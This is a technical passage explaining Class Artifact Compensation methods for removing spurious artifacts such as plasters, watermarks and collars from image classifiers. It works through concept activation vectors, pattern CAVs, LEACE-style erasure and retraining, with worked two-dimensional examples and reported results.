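If class A is "benign" and the artifact is a plaster, the last row is a melanoma with a plaster, a case that does not occur in the ISIC photographs. The classifier gets every training sample right, so training does not correct its use of the first activation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise describes the original setting of P-ClArC as a classification problem in which one class sometimes contains an artifact that never appears in the others.

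The samples with the artifact have mean (2, 1). If $X^-$ contains only clean samples of class A, with mean (0, 1), the shift is (2, 0), which is correct. If it contains equal numbers from both classes, the clean mean is (0, 0) and the shift becomes (2, 1). The extra 1 in the second place comes from the difference between the classes, not the artifact. Subtracting this shift from a class A sample with the artifact gives (0, 0), a score of zero, which removes the valid evidence for class A along with the artifact. The clean samples should therefore come from the same class as the samples with the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues did this when they made artificial examples of ISIC artifacts by drawing 1,000 clean images from the classes associated with each artifact and pasting the artifact onto them.

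Even with the right $\delta$, the backward shift works only on samples that contain the artifact. It correctly moves the class B sample from (2, −1) to (0, −1). But it also moves a clean class A sample from (0, 1) to (−2, 1), where the score is −1 and the prediction is wrong. Anyone using the shift must therefore first decide which new samples contain the artifact.

In input space, a single shift suits an artifact that always looks the same and stays in the same place, but plasters vary in appearance and position. If a plaster covers a given pixel in a tenth of the affected photographs and is 0.5 brighter than the skin, the difference of means at that pixel is only 0.05. Adding $\delta$ would slightly tint the whole photograph instead of producing a plaster. Feature space can be more suitable because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. A unit that detects plasters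 responds to one anywhere in the photograph, and after averaging over positions, the response may be similar wherever the plaster was.

Paired samples do not guarantee a correct shift either. Bareeva and colleagues point out that the green box can hide a bird's beak, so the two activation vectors may also differ in how strongly they represent the beak. They average over many pairs to reduce this problem, but some of the error should remain, because averaging cancels differences that vary in both directions and a box can only hide a beak, never add one. Suppose the activations measure the box and the beak, and clean birds are at (0, 1). If the box hides the beak in half of the pictures, the mean with the box is (2, 0.5) and the shift is (2, −0.5). Subtracting this shift gives a beak activation of 1.5 for birds whose beak was visible and 0.5 for birds whose beak was hidden, when both should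 be 1.

### A pixel blend

An additive shift adds the same brightness to dark and light pixels. A semi-transparent watermark affects dark pixels more than light ones if the mark is white, so Anders and colleagues also describe a blend in input space. Each pixel of the result is a weighted average of the original pixel $x$ and the artifact's pixel $a$:

$$h^+(x) = w\,x + (1-w)\,a ,$$

where the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from pixel to pixel. If the original pixel is 0.4, the artifact is 1.0 and the weight of the original is 0.25, the result is $0.25\cdot 0.4 + 0.75\cdot 1.0 = 0.85$. It matters which of the two $w$ multiplies, and the preprint is inconsistent about this. With the weights exchanged, the result would be 0.55.

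Solving for $x$ gives the backward model,

$$h^-(x') = \frac{x' - (1-w)\,a}{w} ,$$

which recovers $(0.85-0.75)/0.25 = 0.4$. For an opaque artifact $w$ is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Even a nearly opaque artifact causes trouble, because the division magnifies small errors. An image file with 256 brightness levels rounds each pixel by up to about 0.002. At $w=0.25$ this becomes an error of at most 0.008 in the recovered pixel, which nobody would notice. At $w=0.01$ it can reach 0.2, a fifth of the whole range from black to white.

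With unpaired images, minimizing the least-squares objective over both $w$ and $a$ can't determine the weight. The minimum is again the degenerate solution, with $w=0$ and $a$ equal to the mean pixel of the images with the artifact. The weight could instead be estimated from the spread of the pixel values, because blending with a fixed mark multiplies a pixel's standard deviation by $w$. If a pixel has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the clean images and 0.05 in the watermarked ones, $w$ is 0.25. If its mean rises from 0.4 to 0.85, the artifact's value at that pixel is $(0.85-0.25\cdot 0.4)/0.75 = 1.0$. This works only if the two collections are alike apart from the watermark and the watermark always falls on the same pixels.

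For artifacts that move, Bareeva and colleagues blended one real example at a time. They used a VGG-16 to compute heatmaps showing which pixels of an ISIC photograph activated the direction for an artifact, such as a plaster or a reflection of the lamp, and discarded by hand the heatmaps that highlighted something else. They then blended each remaining artifact image with a clean photograph, weighting each pixel of the artifact image by its heatmap value and the corresponding clean pixel by one minus that value. The result shows one particular plaster in a particular place instead of an average of all plasters. Its quality depends on how well the heatmap outlines the object, because a heatmap that is too wide also copies skin from the other patient, and one that is too narrow leaves out part of the plaster.

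### An affine map

In feature space, Anders and colleagues use an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + vv^\top z .$$

Here $v$ is the artifact's concept activation vector (CAV), a unit vector that represents the artifact, and $z$ is a reference point. Multiplying $x$ by $I-vv^\top$ removes $vv^\top x$, the part of $x$ that lies along $v$. The last term replaces it with the corresponding part of $z$, so only the part of $x$ along $v$ changes.

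In the two-dimensional example the artifact changes only the first activation, so the correct direction is $v=(1,0)$. As the reference point for the backward model, take the clean class A sample, $z=(0,1)$. For the class B sample with the artifact,

$$h^-(2,-1) = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

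The score of the class B sample with the artifact falls from 1 to −1, so the classifier now assigns it to class B. The class A sample with the artifact moves from (2, 1) to (0, 1), and its score falls from 3 to 1 but stays positive. Using a class A sample as the reference doesn't push the class B sample towards class A, because the map uses only the component of $z$ along $v$, which is zero for both clean samples.

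The two clean samples also stay where they are. Unlike the backward shift, this map doesn't require deciding beforehand which samples contain the artifact, so a network can apply it to every input as a fixed layer.

The forward model has the same formula with a different reference point. With the mean of the samples that contain the artifact, $z=(2,1)$, the map sends the clean class B sample (0, −1) to (2, −1). *Reveal to Revise* (2023) and *From Hope to Safety* (2023) both write the map as a shift whose size depends on the sample,

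$$h(x) = x + \gamma(x)\,v, \qquad \gamma(x) = v^\top(z-x),$$

where the second equation holds for a $v$ of length 1. They choose $\gamma(x)$ so that the component along $v$ equals its average over the clean samples when removing the artifact, or over the samples with the artifact when adding it. In the example, the backward map has $\gamma=-2$ for a sample with the artifact and $\gamma=0$ for a clean one.

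The last term in the affine map should have a plus sign, though the preprint prints it as a plus in one place and a minus in another. If clean samples have an average component of 3 along $v$, the plus sets the component to 3, while the minus sets it to −3, which may be a value the network has never received. The wrong sign would have no effect in the two-dimensional example, because the component of $z$ is zero there.

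Bareeva and colleagues derive the backward map from a different objective. They look for the smallest change that gives a sample the clean component along $v$:

$$\min_p \|p-x\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v^\top(p-z)=0 .$$

The shortest way to change the component along $v$ is to move along $v$, so $p=x-\lambda v$. The condition then gives $\lambda=v^\top(x-z)$, which is the affine map. Minimising the change to the sample justifies this map better than the least-squares objective does, because it penalises changes to everything else in the sample. It also doesn't lead to the constant solution, since replacing each sample with an average would be a much larger change than necessary.

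The derivation also extends to several artifacts. With their directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the smallest change that corrects all of them is

$$h^-(x) = x - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(x-z) ,$$

where $z$ is now the mean of the samples that contain none of the artifacts. The inverse matrix accounts for directions that overlap. Take $v_1=(1,0,0)$, $v_2=(0.6,0.8,0)$, a reference point at the origin and the sample (2, 1, 5). Removing $v_1$ gives (0, 1, 5), and then removing $v_2$ gives (−0.48, 0.36, 5), which has a component along $v_1$ again. The joint formula gives (0, 0, 5).

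Along $v$, however, the affine map still replaces every value with the same average, as the degenerate solution did for the whole sample. If a clean sample at (0.5, 1) acquires the artifact and moves to (2.5, 1), the backward map sends it to (0, 1) instead of (0.5, 1). Losing the original value is harmless only if the variation among clean samples along $v$ is unrelated to the class. Bareeva and colleagues give a stricter version of the assumption behind P-ClArC, that all other concepts are orthogonal to the artifact's direction and clean samples therefore do not vary along it.

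The least-squares objective is no help in choosing $v$. For a given direction, the backward map lowers the loss by

$$\operatorname{Var}(v^\top x^+) + (v^\top\delta)^2 ,$$

where the variance is taken over the samples with the artifact. The second term rewards a direction along which the artifact shifts the mean, but the first rewards any direction along which these samples vary widely. Suppose the artifact shifts the first activation by 2 and has no other effect, while the second activation varies among the affected samples with a variance of 9. The direction (1, 0) then lowers the loss by 4, and (0, 1) lowers it by 9. Minimising the loss would erase the valid feature and leave the artifact untouched. ClArC therefore needs a separate estimate of $v$, and any error in that estimate carries over into the map.

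### Measuring the network's sensitivity

A forward model also gives a way to measure how much a classifier relies on the artifact. Anders and colleagues use a sensitivity score, $S$, the mean change in the output when the model adds the artifact to clean samples. For a single output $f$, such as the logit of one class, it can be written as

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x^-\in X^-}\big[f(h^+(x^-)) - f(x^-)\big] .$$

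A corresponding score for the backward model averages the change in the classifier's output when the model removes the artifact from samples that contain it. In the two-dimensional example, adding the artifact raises the output from 1 to 3 for class A samples and from −1 to 1 for class B samples, so $S=2$. This moves class B samples across the decision boundary at zero. If an artifact raises the output for some samples and lowers it for others, the changes can cancel in a signed average, so the mean absolute change is more informative.

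Unlike the AUC of an outlier detector, $S$ depends on the classifier's output, so it can distinguish an artifact that affects predictions from one that is only present in the data. But its reliability depends on the quality of the forward model. The degenerate model maps both kinds of clean sample to (2, 1), which the classifier scores as 3. This changes the score by 2 for class A and 4 for class B, an average of 3 if the two classes are equally common. The extra 1 arises because the model turns class B samples into class A samples, which would change the output of any competent classifier.

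$S$ also cannot show whether a correction that uses the same affine map works. The forward map changes a sample only along $v$, and the backward map then resets the component along $v$ to its clean average. A classifier with the backward map built in at that layer therefore gives the same output with and without the forward map, so $S$ is zero even if $v$ has nothing to do with the artifact. A meaningful test has to add the artifact in another way, such as pasting plasters into the photographs.

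## Estimating the artifact's direction in feature space

The affine map needs the direction $v$ in which the artifact moves the activations. A CAV is an estimate of this direction, computed from the activations at a chosen layer for samples with and without the artifact.

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2018 to measure how a network responds to concepts such as "striped". They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it, and used the classifier's weight vector as the concept's direction. The classifier computes $w^\top a + b$ from the activations $a$ and predicts that the concept is present if the result is positive. Its weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to the decision boundary.

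Anders and colleagues use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \eta \sum_i \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - t_i\,(w^\top a_i + b)\big),$$

where $t_i$ is $+1$ for samples with the artifact and $-1$ for clean ones. The sum penalises samples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term favours a wide gap between the two groups, and $\eta$ sets the balance. Dividing $w$ by its length gives $v$. (The formula in the preprint lacks the 1, and without it $w=0$ would be a perfect solution.)

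As with the additive shift, both groups should come from the same class. Otherwise the classifier could use the difference between the classes to tell the groups apart, and its weight vector would contain part of that difference.

The direction $v$ describes how the artifact changes the activations of one class, so it may not fit the other classes. Anders and colleagues suspect that this is why suppressing the colour artifacts in coloured MNIST worked unevenly.

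### Why the best separating direction can be wrong

The earlier classifier adds two activations and predicts class A if the sum is positive. The artifact raises only the first activation, by 2, so the correct direction is (1, 0).

Real samples scatter around their means. Suppose that within each of the two groups of class A samples, both activations have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.75. The first activation then tends to be below its mean when the second is above its mean.

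This makes the second activation useful for detecting the artifact, although the artifact never changes it. A first activation of 1 is halfway between the clean mean of 0 and the artifact mean of 2, so it doesn't show on its own whether a sample contains the artifact. But suppose the sample's second activation is 2, which is 1 above the mean. At that value, the first activation averages −0.75 among clean samples and 1.25 among samples with the artifact. The sample's first activation is much closer to 1.25, so the sample probably contains the artifact.

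To find the best weights, we can fix the first at 1 and call the second $c$. The means stay 2 apart for any $c$ because they do not differ in the second activation. The variance of the weighted sum is $1 - 1.5c + c^2$, which is smallest at $c = 0.75$. The best direction is therefore (1, 0.75), or (0.8, 0.6) at length 1. Linear discriminant analysis gives the same direction through the formula $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the groups and $\delta$ is the difference between their means. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) proves that logistic regression also gives such a tilted direction on average, and that SVMs do so when the sample is large enough.

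As a detector, the tilted direction is better. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies 16% of the samples along (1, 0) and only 6.5% along (0.8, 0.6). But as a direction to remove, it fails. With the clean class A sample (0, 1) as the reference point, the backward map has these effects:

| Sample | Before | Score | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
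| Class A, clean | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Class A, with artifact | (2, 1) | 3 | (0.72, 0.04) | 0.76 |
| Class B, clean | (0, −1) | −1 | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.68 |
| Class B, with artifact | (2, −1) | 1 | (1.68, −1.24) | 0.44 |

The corrected classifier assigns everything to class A, including the clean class B sample that it classified correctly before. Because $v$ contains some of the valid feature, the map pushes class B samples towards the value typical of class A. The map also removes only part of the artifact's effect. The artifact still shifts the activations by (0.72, −0.96), which has length 1.2, compared with 2 before the correction.

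### The pattern CAV

The SVM predicts the artifact label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues propose to predict the activations from the label instead. With $q_i = 1$ for samples that contain the artifact and 0 for clean ones, they choose the vector $h$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \big\|a_i - q_i h - b\big\|^2 .$$

This is a separate regression for each activation, and the slope of a regression on one variable is the covariance divided by the variance:

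$$h = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)} .$$

Let $\pi$ be the share of samples with the artifact. The mean of all activations is $\pi\mu^+ + (1-\pi)\mu^-$, so

$$\operatorname{cov}(a,q) = \pi\mu^+ - \pi\big(\pi\mu^+ + (1-\pi)\mu^-\big) = \pi(1-\pi)(\mu^+-\mu^-) .$$

The variance of a 0/1 label is $\pi(1-\pi)$, and dividing by it leaves $h = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. The pattern CAV is therefore the additive shift $\delta$, scaled to length 1 for use in the affine map. In the example it is (1, 0) for any covariance, because scatter unrelated to the label has the same mean in both groups.

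The pattern CAV also works well when one activation has a larger scale than another. Suppose an artifact shifts two activations by (1, 1) and a logistic regression gives them the weights (1, 1). Multiplying the first activation by 1,000 changes the shift to (1000, 1), but a regression with no penalty on large weights can make the same predictions with the weights (0.001, 1). The weights are then almost at right angles to the shift. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the activations beforehand brings classifier weights closer to the true direction, though not as close as the pattern CAV.

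Random errors in the artifact labels do little harm to the pattern CAV. If a share $\alpha$ of the samples labelled as containing the artifact is clean and a share $\beta$ of those labelled clean contains it, the difference of means becomes $(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\delta$, which is shorter but has the same direction. Errors from SpRAy are more harmful because SpRAy tends to label an image clean if the network recognised it mainly by valid features, so the two groups then also differ in those features. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests CAV-based corrections with both true and SpRAy labels, and reports that SpRAy struggles with complex features.

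The pattern CAV still needs enough samples. For example, a layer might have 500 units that vary independently with a variance of 1, and an artifact might shift the activations by a vector of length 2. With 100 images in each group, each component of the estimated difference would be off by about 0.14. Over 500 units, these errors would form a vector of length 3.2, which is longer than the shift, and the cosine between the estimate and the truth would be only about 0.53. With 5,000 images per group, it would be about 0.98. Small samples also make classifier weights less reliable, and Pahde and colleagues show in two-dimensional examples that the weights can change direction with the random seed.

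### Tests against a known direction

Pahde and colleagues used three datasets in which they controlled the concept to measure the error in a CAV's direction in a real network. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC. In a dataset of hand radiographs for estimating children's bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups. They also rendered FunnyBirds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, with all other parts chosen at random.

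They computed the activations of each image with and without the concept. The difference is the true direction for that image, and its cosine with the CAV measures their agreement. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, on all three datasets, the pattern CAV aligned better with the true direction than the SVM's weight vector. As in the two-dimensional example, the SVM better separated images with the concept from those without it.

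*From Hope to Safety* reports a similar test from 2023, also on VGG-16. The pattern CAV had a cosine above 0.9 with the average true direction, while four kinds of classifier weights had cosines below 0.6. These weights were further off than the direction (0.8, 0.6) in the example, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct direction and misclassified all of class B.

Each FunnyBirds class has only one defining part, so a network trained on these classes has to use that part, and a good CAV should show that the output depends on the part. The usual measure is the TCAV score, the share of images for which a small step along the CAV raises the output for the class. A score of 0.5 means no influence. With pattern CAVs, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks that Pahde and colleagues trained. With classifier weights, the score understated the dependence for VGG-16 and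 EfficientNet-B0 but not for ResNet-18.

Pahde and colleagues then used the CAVs to correct networks with RR-ClArC, which fine-tunes a network while penalizing changes in its output along the CAV. The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, when every test image contained the artifact.

| Network | Artifact | Uncorrected | SVM CAV | Pattern CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Timestamp | 28 | 36 | 69 |
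| VGG-16 | Brightness | 50 | 70 | 75 |
| ResNet-18 | Timestamp | 54 | 59 | 73 |
| ResNet-18 | Brightness | 48 | 73 | 67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55 | 54 | 61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46 | 50 | 61 |

The researchers tuned the penalty strength separately for each CAV, so some of these differences may come from the tuning. For the timestamp on VGG-16, however, every CAV ended up with the same strength, so the rise from 36% to 69% is the best evidence that the direction matters. The pattern CAV lowered VGG-16's accuracy on clean images by at most 2 percentage points, but for the timestamp on ResNet-18 it lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 76%.

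For the real plasters in ISIC, the choice of CAV made much less difference. On VGG-16, accuracy on images with a pasted plaster rose from 75% to 78% with the SVM's CAV and to 79% with the pattern CAV. But the pattern CAV reduced the plaster's share of the relevance from 51% to 31%, while the SVM's reduced it only to 46%. On EfficientNet-B0, the pattern CAV lowered accuracy from 82% to 79% on images with a plaster and from 87% to 84% on clean ones. Pahde and colleagues point out that plasters had little effect on the uncorrected EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-18, and that their automatic method of cutting out plasters makes errors.

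Another possible reason is that the timestamp suits the pattern CAV unusually well. The researchers chose which melanoma images received it, so it should be the main difference between those images and the other melanomas. By contrast, patients who wear a plaster may also differ from other patients in age or in the clinic that photographed them, and any such difference the network detects becomes part of the difference of means.

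### A heatmap of the CAV

Measuring the true direction requires a way to add the artifact to an image. When there is none, Anders and colleagues check the CAV with a heatmap. They cut the network off after the chosen layer, attach the linear classifier that produced the CAV, and run LRP backwards from its output. The heatmap shows which pixels count as evidence for the artifact rather than for the class. *From Hope to Safety* makes the same kind of heatmap for any CAV by starting LRP from the product $v^\top a$.

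For the plasters on VGG-16, the heatmap was diffuse at an early layer, with some positive relevance on the lesion. At a later layer, it marked the plasters precisely, and the lesion was neutral or counted as evidence against the artifact. In coloured MNIST, the heatmap for a blue digit put most relevance on the red and green channels. This is correct because turning a white digit blue means lowering its red and green values.

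A heatmap that misses the artifact is a good reason to reject a CAV, but one that highlights it is only weak evidence that the CAV's direction is right. In *From Hope to Safety*, all types of CAV highlighted the artifact on ISIC, the radiographs and ImageNet, including those with a cosine below 0.6. The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. For the sample (2, 1), the artifact's activation contributes 1.6 to the projection onto the tilted direction (0.8, 0.6), and the valid activation contributes 0.6. Nearly three quarters of the relevance would fall on the artifact, even though removing this direction ruins the classifier.

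Another check is to add the CAV to the activations of ordinary images and see how the predictions change. When Anders and colleagues did this at the later layer, the average probability of the benign class that contains the plasters rose from 0.51 to 0.94, while that of the true class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. The CAV therefore represents something the network associates with the benign class. A direction made up of the normal features of a benign mole would also pass this check, so the check is useful only together with the heatmap.

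### Features that always come with the artifact

Some ImageNet pictures of the class "stole" have rounded corners, and all of those pictures also show the same person wearing the same blue stole. The artifact label therefore marks the corners, the person and the blue stole together, and the difference of means contains all three.

Suppose rounded corners raise the first activation by 2 and the blue stole raises the valid activation by 1. Images with the artifact have a mean of (2, 2) and clean images a mean of (0, 1), so the pattern CAV points along (2, 1). The backward map moves a clean class B sample from (0, −1) to (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 0.2 and the prediction is class A. The pattern CAV is unaffected by scatter unrelated to the label, but it includes the stole's effect because the stole is perfectly correlated with the label.

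Anders and colleagues found that suppressing the CAV in VGG-16 affected the two features differently depending on the layer. At an early layer, the corners lost relevance. At a later layer, mainly the blue stole lost relevance, and the corners gained some. They conclude that example images alone cannot define this artifact. More images of the same kind would not help, but images with rounded corners and different garments would, and these are easy to make by rounding the corners of clean images.

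Shirt collars are harder to add realistically. Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to classify gender on Adience, a collection of face photographs, and the network learned to treat a collar as a sign of a man. They estimated the CAV from hand-picked photographs of men with and without collars. Its heatmap assigned most of the relevance to the collar, but some to uncovered ears, which often appear in the same pictures. The correction reduced the relevance of both, although nobody had decided to remove the ears. This is not necessarily a loss, because the ears may be a Clever Hans feature too.

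On photographs of women, the heatmap located collars less precisely. The correction mostly reduced relevance on the eyes and hairline, and in one picture the collar gained relevance. Women with collars are rare in Adience, so the researchers could not estimate the CAV reliably from women, and the direction they found among men did not work well for women.

### What linear concept erasure guarantees

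Linear concept erasure is the related problem of changing activations so that no linear classifier can recover a label from them. *LEACE* (2023) calls activations linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier predicts the label with a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Convex losses include the usual ones for training linear classifiers.

*LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant answer exactly when all groups have the same mean. Equal means are enough because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss over a group is at least as large as its loss at the group's mean. If the means are equal, the classifier gives the same answer at each of them, so always giving that answer does at least as well as using the classifier.

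For a yes-or-no label, an affine correction therefore has to reduce the difference of means to zero. The map with $I - vv^\top$ does this only if $v$ is parallel to $\delta$, so a single projection provides the guarantee with the pattern CAV but not with tilted classifier weights. In the example, projecting out the tilted direction leaves a difference of (0.72, −0.96), and a new linear classifier trained on the corrected activations could still label about 68% of the samples correctly.

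Iterative nullspace projection removes the remainder by training a classifier, projecting out its direction, and repeating this on the result until no classifier does better than guessing. In the example, the second direction is (0.6, −0.8), and removing it as well leaves both activations constant. This eliminates the artifact, along with everything that distinguished class A from class B. A single projection along the difference of means would have kept the second activation.

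The LEACE method itself looks for the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that makes the activations linearly guarded. For a yes-or-no label its formula reduces to

$$r(a) = a - \frac{w^\top(a-\mu)}{w^\top\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the samples. It moves each sample along the difference of means, as the pattern CAV does, but uses the weights of the linear discriminant to decide how far. In the example, with equal numbers of class A samples with and without the artifact, the average squared change is 1.44, compared with 2 for an ordinary projection along $\delta$.

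This advantage holds for the samples used to estimate the mean and covariance, and in ClArC those samples come from one class. With the clean sample (0, 1) as the reference point in place of $\mu$, the LEACE formula moves both class B samples to (1.5, −1), where the score is 0.5 and the prediction is wrong. Its weights correct for scatter within class A, so it wrongly adjusts for class B's low second activation as if that were scatter too. The ordinary projection moves both samples to (0, −1) and classifies them correctly, so it seems safer when the estimate comes from a single class.

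Linear guardedness also doesn't guarantee that an artifact has been removed, because the later layers are not linear. Suppose light plasters raise an activation by 2, dark ones lower it by 2, and both are equally common. The mean activation is then the same with and without a plaster, so the activations are linearly guarded before any erasure, but a later layer can still detect a plaster from the size of the deviation. *LEACE* erases the label at every layer of a language model in turn, whereas P-ClArC uses one layer.

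A correction for the whole dataset can leave the artifact detectable within each class. Suppose the artifact raises an activation by 1 in class A and lowers it by 1 in class B. With equal numbers of both classes, the overall means with and without the artifact are the same, so there is nothing to erase, but a classifier that knows the class can easily find the artifact. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each class of the task. It adds that some linear scores may still be useful for ranking samples when the means are equal, since ranking does not depend on a convex loss.

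The guarantee also does not protect valid features that correlate with the label, so LEACE would erase the blue stole along with the rounded corners. A later method, SPLINCE, also requires the covariance between the activations and the task label to stay the same, which protects the information that linear classifiers use to tell the classes apart.

### Artifacts that need several directions

A yes-or-no label has only one difference of means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that LEACE therefore removes at most one direction, counted after rescaling the activations to have equal variance and no correlation. A single CAV also removes at most one direction, but an artifact that varies in appearance may move the activations in several. Even a plain timestamp varies in its effect. *From Hope to Safety* found that a black timestamp on a dark background barely changed the activations.

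Suppose red plasters shift two activations by (2, 0) and blue ones by (0, 2), and both colours are equally common. If both are labelled "plaster", the difference of means is (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves (1, −1) for red plasters and (−1, 1) for blue ones. These average to zero, so the activations are linearly guarded. But a unit in the next layer that responds to the first activation minus the second receives 2 from a red plaster both before and after the correction.

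More detailed labels solve this if someone can supply them. The theorem in *LEACE* covers labels with any number of values, and $k$ values give up to $k-1$ directions. With the labels "none", "red" and "blue", the correction removes both shifts. Using a separate CAV for each colour in the joint formula for several artifacts also removes both. However, removing each additional direction also removes any valid information that varies along it, and each colour needs enough images of its own.

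RLACE sets the number of directions in advance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as training a linear predictor to recover the label and a linear transformation of limited rank to prevent this. RLACE still requires a label. If the label stays "plaster", a higher limit helps little with an artifact like the two-coloured plasters, because removing one direction already prevents any linear predictor from recovering the label. Vitry and colleagues avoid labels by subtracting several concepts at once, though with limited success on CelebA.

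## Unlearning the artifact by retraining or suppressing it by projection

Once ClArC has estimated the artifact's direction, it can correct the classifier in two ways. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to samples of every class and continues training until the classifier no longer relies on it. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts the backward map as a fixed layer, without training the network.

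### Adding the artifact to every class

A-ClArC has these steps:

1. Compute the activations of the labelled samples at the chosen layer $l$.
2. Estimate the forward model $h^+$ from these activations and the artifact labels.
3. After layer $l$, insert a layer that applies $h^+$ to a sample's activations with probability $p$ and otherwise passes them on unchanged.
4. Train the layers above $l$ for several passes through the data and keep layers 1 to $l$ fixed.
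5. Take the inserted layer out again.

The pseudocode by Anders and colleagues leaves out the last step, but a classifier in use shouldn't add artifacts to its inputs.

The class labels stay the same throughout. A melanoma whose activations now contain a plaster still has the label "melanoma", so the classifier makes an error whenever it relies on the plaster. The two-activation classifier from the earlier examples shows what training does with such errors. Its score is $s = w^\top a$ with $w=(1,1)$, and the artifact raises the first activation by 2. With the logistic loss and a step size of 1, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

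$$\Delta w = \frac1n\sum_i t_i\,\sigma(-t_i s_i)\,a_i , \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} ,$$

where $t_i$ is $+1$ for class A and $-1$ for class B. The factor $\sigma(-t_i s_i)$ is close to 1 for samples that the classifier gets badly wrong and close to 0 for those it gets clearly right.

The original training data contain clean samples of both classes and class A samples with the artifact. If these three groups are equally common, a training step changes the weights from (1, 1) to (1.03, 1.20), which makes the classifier rely slightly more on the artifact. A-ClArC adds class B samples with the artifact, at (2, −1), which the classifier wrongly assigns to class A. If this group is as common as the others, the same step instead gives (0.66, 1.33). The score of the added samples falls from 1 to about 0, and further steps make it negative. Anders and colleagues completed the retraining on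 a similar two-dimensional example, and the resulting decision boundary resembled that of a classifier trained without the artifact.

The random choice in step 3 matters because it gives each class samples both with and without the artifact, so the classifier's constant term can't offset the artifact's effect across all of them. *From Hope to Safety* describes A-ClArC as adding the artifact to all samples during fine-tuning, but then the constant term can compensate while the artifact's weight stays above zero. For example, if the first activation is 2 for every sample, gradient descent that starts from a weight of 1 and a constant of 0 ends near 0.2 and −0.4. The artifact would still raise the score of a new image by 0.4.

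Adding the artifact to both classes at the same rate also leaves some of the correlation. About half of the benign lesions in ISIC have a plaster. With $p=0.5$, the plaster would appear in 75% of the benign samples and 50% of the malignant ones, so it would still be weak evidence for "benign". Adding it only to malignant samples, at a rate of 50%, would make the two shares equal. Anders and colleagues suggest balancing the classes this way, although their pseudocode uses a single rate for all samples.

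The lower layers stay fixed because the direction $v$ comes from their output. If they changed during training, a plaster might move the activations in another direction, and training on $h^+$ would make the upper layers ignore a direction that no longer corresponds to a plaster. When the artifact is modeled in input space, no layers come before it, so the whole network can adapt.

### Fixing the artifact component

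P-ClArC also starts with the activations and artifact labels, from which it estimates the direction $v$ and the mean $z$ of the clean samples. It then inserts the backward map after layer $l$, where the map stays in place for every input. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* includes P-ClArC in its comparison of correction methods partly because the method requires little computation.

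If the rest of the network is linear, the inserted layer can be merged into it. For a head with weights $w$ and constant $b$,

$$w^\top h^-(a) + b = w^\top (I-vv^\top)\,a + w^\top vv^\top z + b ,$$

which is again a linear classifier, with

$$w' = (I-vv^\top)\,w, \qquad b' = b + (w^\top v)(v^\top z) .$$

The new weights have no component along $v$, so the artifact can't affect the score. The new constant makes up for what that component used to contribute to the scores of clean samples. In the example, $v=(1,0)$ and $z=(0,1)$ give $w'=(0,1)$ and $b'=0$. Class A samples then score 1 and class B samples −1, with or without the artifact.

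The choice of $z$ determines where the boundary lies. Training with an artifact in class A can leave the boundary too close to the clean class A samples, because the artifact samples are already far from it on the correct side. Suppose the classifier in the example had a constant of −0.5. Clean samples would then score 0.5 in class A and −1.5 in class B, and P-ClArC would preserve these scores. Anders and colleagues mention using the mean of all class A samples as $z$ instead. If a quarter of them contain the artifact, this mean has a component of 0.5 along $v$, the constant becomes 0, and the scores become 1 and −1. If half contain it, the constant becomes 0.5 and the boundary is too close to class B. Using this mean also changes the output for clean images, which P-ClArC is supposed to leave unchanged.

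### Which method can learn other features

P-ClArC removes one component of the weights and leaves the others unchanged. If the classifier had relied only on the artifact, with weights (1, 0), P-ClArC would leave (0, 0) and every input would get the same score. The classifier could still recover with A-ClArC, because class A and class B samples differ in the second activation and training would raise that activation's weight.

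Anders and colleagues therefore say that P-ClArC suppresses an artifact but does not unlearn it, and that it will not improve generalization. The second claim is too strong, because in the example with weights (1, 1), P-ClArC corrects the prediction for a class B sample with the artifact, which is better generalization to a case missing from the training data. But P-ClArC can't give the classifier a feature that it had not learned to use. Anders and colleagues see its value in estimating how well a network would do without using the artifact. *Class Artifact Compensation*, a summary of the methods by Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute that helped develop them, gives this as a purpose of all the methods.

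A-ClArC is also limited, because its retrained upper layers can only use what the fixed layers pass on. If layer $l$ discards the fine detail of a lesion's border, retraining the layers above it cannot restore that detail.

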